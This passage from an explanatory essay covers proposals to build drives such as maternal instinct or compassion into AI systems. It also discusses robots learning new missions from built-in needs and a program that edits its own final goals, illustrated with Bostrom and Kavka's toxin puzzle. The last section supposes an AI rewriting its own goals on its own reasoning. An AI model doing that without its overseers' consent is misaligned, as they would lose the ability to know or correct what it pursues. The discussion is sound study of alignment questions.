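Other researchers would rather build in a drive from the start. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, suggested in 2025 that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts. A mother is more intelligent than her baby, yet the baby can get her to do what it needs. Hinton admitted he didn't know how to build this. In 2026, Byrnes was working on a related idea, which was to build something like human compassion and Approval Reward into AI systems that learn the way brains do.

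Both proposals assume that a machine won't come to care about people just by understanding them. Evidence from psychopathy supports this. If a designed drive worked, the machine could learn to want good things for particular people its designers had never heard of.

The difficulty is choosing what the drive should respond to. Harlow's infant monkeys became attached to a block of wood wrapped in cloth. A machine with a badly designed maternal instinct might devote itself to a doll, and greater intelligence would only make it better at looking after the doll.

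Some robots already have a simple version of this arrangement. Their designers build in a few needs, such as keeping the battery charged, and the robots learn further goals, or missions, that help meet those needs. A robot might learn to keep a corridor clear because the corridor leads to its charger, much as Wolfe's chimpanzees learned to work for poker chips. Nobody programmed this new mission. The robot learned it because it served a need the robot already had.

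### A program that edits its own goals

A machine might also be able to change its final goals directly, which people can't do. Bostrom points out that it could have good reason to, because other agents may refuse to make a deal with a machine that will break its promises whenever that suits its goals. If it can give itself the final goal of keeping its promises, and let the others inspect the change, they can trust it.

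A program that can set its own goals could win the million dollars in Kavka's toxin puzzle. A minute before midnight, it would give itself the goal of drinking the toxin, and the scanner would find a real intention. The program would have worked out by reasoning alone that it should have a new final want, and then acquired it, though the billionaire might call this cheating, as he would if a person hired a hypnotist. The program would still have needed to want the money first to have any reason to make the change.
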